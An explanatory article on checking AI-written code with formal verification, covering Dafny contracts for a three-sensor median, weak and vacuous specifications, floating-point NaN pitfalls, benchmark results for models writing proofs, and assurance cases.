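Dafny, Verus (for Rust) and Frama-C (for C) send the formulas to an automatic solver. In Lean, the author writes the proof, often with automated tactics, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

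Here is a Dafny contract for the median of three readings:

```dafny
method Combine(a: real, b: real, c: real) returns (m: real)
  // At least two readings are no higher than m
  ensures (a <= m && b <= m) || (a <= m && c <= m) || (b <= m && c <= m)
  // At least two readings are no lower than m
  ensures (a >= m && b >= m) || (a >= m && c >= m) || (b >= m && c >= m)
```

If at least two readings are no higher than `m`, then `m` can't be below the middle reading, and if at least two are no lower, `m` can't be above it. When both conditions hold, `m` must be the middle reading.

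To prove that the median function meets this contract, the solver has to check each path through the code. On one path, `a` is greater than `b`, `c` is less than `b`, and the function returns `b`. Then `b` and `c` are no higher than the result, and `a` and `b` are no lower, so the contract holds. The reasoning for the other paths is similar. The mean function fails the contract because for readings of 100, 100 and 0 it returns 66.7, and only one reading is below that.

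Now suppose somebody writes a weaker contract, that the result lies between the smallest and the largest reading:

```dafny
  ensures a <= m || b <= m || c <= m
  ensures a >= m || b >= m || c >= m
```

Both the median and the mean meet this contract, which accepts any result from 0 to 100 for the inputs 100, 100 and 0. A tool could prove that either function meets the contract, so its report would not reveal that the code computes the wrong one.

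Even with the right contract, a proof applies only to the model of the program that the tool uses. Dafny's `real` numbers are exact, but C rounds its floating-point numbers and has a special value, "not a number" (NaN), for which comparisons such as `<` and `>` are always false. If the third sensor delivers NaN, the C median function returns NaN. A check for "90 degrees or more" is then false, and the machine keeps running. Hypothesis tries NaN by default, so a property-based test of the C function could find this problem, which a Dafny proof would miss. A proof that the result is correct usually doesn't cover how long the function takes to run.

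### How often can models write verified code?

Models have become much better at writing proofs. DafnyBench has 782 programs with their contracts, and the model must fill in the hints the solver needs. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), Claude 3 Opus had the best success rate when the benchmark came out, at 68%. *AxDafny* (2026) reports 92.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

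Success rates also vary by tool. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives rates of 82.2% for Dafny, 44.3% for Verus and 26.8% for Lean in early tests on a benchmark of more than 12,000 contracts. These tests counted a task as solved if at least one model solved it.

VeriContest, a benchmark of competition problems in Rust, scores the parts of the job separately. Its authors gave GPT-5.5 one attempt at each task, and Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, list its results:

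| Task | Solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Write the code | 92.18% |
| Write the specification | 48.31% |
| Write the proof, given code and specification | 13.95% |
| Write all of them from the description | 5.29% |

Serbanuta and colleagues then attempted the proofs with Claude Opus 5.5 and their own verifier, which translates Rust into Lean. The agents could read Lean's error messages and try again. They proved all 1,325 theorems for the benchmark's 1,007 problems in about 35 hours, with a median cost of $1.20 and a median time of 3.4 minutes per theorem. The researchers work for the company that makes the verifier, but their commercial interest matters less than usual because Lean's kernel checked every proof.

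Testing matters more for establishing whether the theorems describe the original programs. The researchers tested the translation by running the Lean and Rust versions of 105 programs on 19,555 inputs, and found no differences. They also had to restate the specifications. Test suites confirmed 658 of the 1,007 restatements, and an agent reviewed the rest, partly by sampling.

The improvement over GPT-5.5 comes from both feedback and a newer model. The researchers also ran the benchmark's original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. Opus 5.5 solved 49 of them, but only 18 on the first attempt. The Verus proofs have been public since May 2026, so the model may have seen some of them in training, whereas the Lean proofs didn't exist before.

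Larger programs are still difficult. In *Vero* (2026), agents must write and prove whole repositories in Lean. The best configuration completed 27 of the 43 repositories, and 10 were not completed by any configuration. The benchmark also largely leaves out concurrent programs, whose timing errors are among the hardest to find by testing.

Most of these results assume that a good specification already exists. *P³* (2026) compares eight benchmarks of verified code, and only two require the model to write the specification.

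### Contracts that are too weak or wrong

Silva and colleagues developed a way to detect weak contracts automatically. They call a contract strong if it allows exactly one result for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input.

To show that a contract is strong, their tool writes a small program that calls the function twice with the same inputs. Dafny must then prove, using only the contract, that the two results are equal. To show that a contract is weak, the tool plants faults in the code and looks for a faulty version, called a mutant, that still satisfies the contract. It then uses Hypothesis to find an input on which the mutant and the original give different results. For the weaker sensor contract, the mean function would be such a mutant, and the readings 100, 100 and 0 would be such an input.

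One function in the data calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that somebody can climb it. Its contract requires only that the answer not be negative, so a mutant that always returns 0 satisfies it, even though the original function returns 462 for a ladder whose single rung is at height 463, with steps of at most 1.

For VeriEquivBench, one of the benchmarks, researchers asked a language model to write a strong and a weak specification for each problem. Among files with a single method, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were actually weak. Across both benchmarks, 3,323 of 3,910 methods had weak specifications, but this is a poor measure of how often models fail, because researchers had asked for many of the weak ones. Tasks with several right answers, such as "find a route", may also need a weak specification, unlike tasks with one right answer, such as "find the middle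 reading".

A strong contract can still be wrong. "The result is the mean of the three readings" allows exactly one result, so it would pass the test for strength even if the code should compute something else.

A verifier can even accept a program whose contract is missing. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method in which a model writes Dafny code that a tool then translates into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had checked, for instance, that they would finish, but not that their results were right. 77.4% of the programs passed the more thorough tests of HumanEval+. The model was following the method's example prompt, which had no postcondition either, so the missing postconditions are mostly a result of the method.

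Contracts for C have to describe memory as well as results. Zhou, Luo and Xu (2026), in *AutoFraming*, show a function that adds two numbers from a list and stores the sum elsewhere. Its main lines, slightly simplified, are:

```c
*eaten = buf[0];
*eaten = *eaten + buf[1];
```

Frama-C proved that a function for summing a list fully met its contract, which an existing tool had written using a language model. But the contract allowed a call that gives the wrong result, because it didn't require the list and the stored sum to occupy separate memory. If the list holds 3 and 5, the function should store 8. If a caller tells it to store the sum in the list's second position, the first line overwrites the 5 with a 3, and the result is 6. Zhou and colleagues analysed how each function uses memory before the model wrote the contract. Their method produced error-free memory conditions for 92.9% of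 84 functions from real C programs, compared with about a third for the best earlier tool.

People also write flawed contracts. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, had coding agents examine CLEVER, a Lean benchmark of 161 tasks with specifications written by people. They found flaws in 80 of the specifications, and the benchmark's authors accepted every finding. In 15 cases, the specification used "and" where it needed "if... then". With this error, the rule "if the list has any elements, the result is its largest" becomes "the list has elements and the result is its largest", which no result can satisfy when the list is empty.

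Trying to prove the code correct exposed only about half of the flawed specifications. The agents still proved an implementation correct against 24 to 34 of them, depending on the model. An earlier study of the same benchmark flagged 18 entries using property-based testing. Comparing each reference specification with a newly written one found far more.

The models' own specifications seem to have been better. With some guidance, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote specifications that were defensible readings of 157 of the 161 tasks, and most of its mistakes were missing constraints. But agents running on the same model judged those specifications, although Sosso and colleagues inspected the results. GPT-5.5's score of 48.31% on VeriContest is more independent because it comes from running specifications against tests.

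### When one model writes the code, the tests and the contract

Suppose a developer asks a model to "combine the three readings", and the model writes a function that returns the mean, a contract that requires the mean, and a test that expects 66.7 for 100, 100 and 0. The test passes and detects nearly every planted fault. The contract is strong, and Dafny proves that the code meets it. The machine still overheats when a sensor fails and reads 0, because the mean is then too low.

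Code and tests can share a common error when the same model writes both. If a model misreads 10% of requests and a separate test writer independently misreads 10%, both misread only 1%, and the tests may still expose the error if the two misreadings differ. If the model writes the tests and repeats each misreading, the tests can miss the errors in the full 10%.

The nearest measurement comes from a system that Vempaty and colleagues built themselves, in which copies of Claude Opus 4.7 write the contract, the code and the proof. Every program in the table had passed Dafny's checks completely, and each part had a postcondition that referred to its separate specification:

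| Benchmark | Fully verified programs | Failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| VeriContest (LeetCode problems) | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

Misread requirements may explain these failures, but so could errors in the translation to Rust or in the hidden tests. The researchers couldn't tell how much each contributed. To isolate errors shared by the code and its contracts, they would have to repeat the experiment with contracts written by a person or a different model and see whether fewer wrong programs passed.

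Passing the hidden tests also didn't guarantee that the contract was correct. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that were verified and passed these tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed the benchmark's checks on the contract, which include running it on correct and incorrect answers.

Aviation rules require independence between programmers and testers for the same reason. Using a different model to write the contract may help, though models trained on much the same text could make the same misreadings. An easier precaution is to have a person decide a few revealing cases. An engineer who can't read Dafny can still say that 100, 100 and 0 should give 100. The search for weak contracts could supply these cases automatically, since it produces an input and two different results that the contract allows.

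### Putting the evidence together in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is good enough for a particular use. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims and links each to evidence. For the temperature sensors, the main claim might be that one broken sensor can't stop the controller from shutting down an overheating machine:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
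|---|---|---|
| Taking the median protects against one broken sensor | An engineer's analysis of how the sensors fail | Two sensors might fail together |
| The contract requires the median | Proof that it allows one result, and cases decided by an engineer | The engineer might misunderstand the system |
| The code meets the contract | A machine-checked proof | The proof uses exact numbers |
| The compiled program behaves as the proof assumes | Property-based tests that include NaN, and comparison with a second version | Inputs that nobody tried |
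| Maintainers can change the code safely | Complexity scores, coding-rule reports and a test suite with a high mutation score | The scores predict maintenance work poorly |

Setting the evidence out like this makes it harder to cite a good result for a claim it doesn't support. Zietsman explains that the rules for aircraft software require evidence to support the particular claim it is cited for and to be consistent with the project's other records. Low cyclomatic complexity can support the claim in the last row of the table, but not the claims in the other rows.

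An assurance case also has to stay valid as the system changes. Zietsman says that IEC 61508 requires this for as long as the system is in use. If a model rewrites the median function, a tool can probably repeat the proof and the tests within minutes. But if the manufacturer connects all three sensors to the same power supply, one fault can disable all three. An engineer then has to reconsider the first claim, even though the code, the contract and the proof haven't changed.
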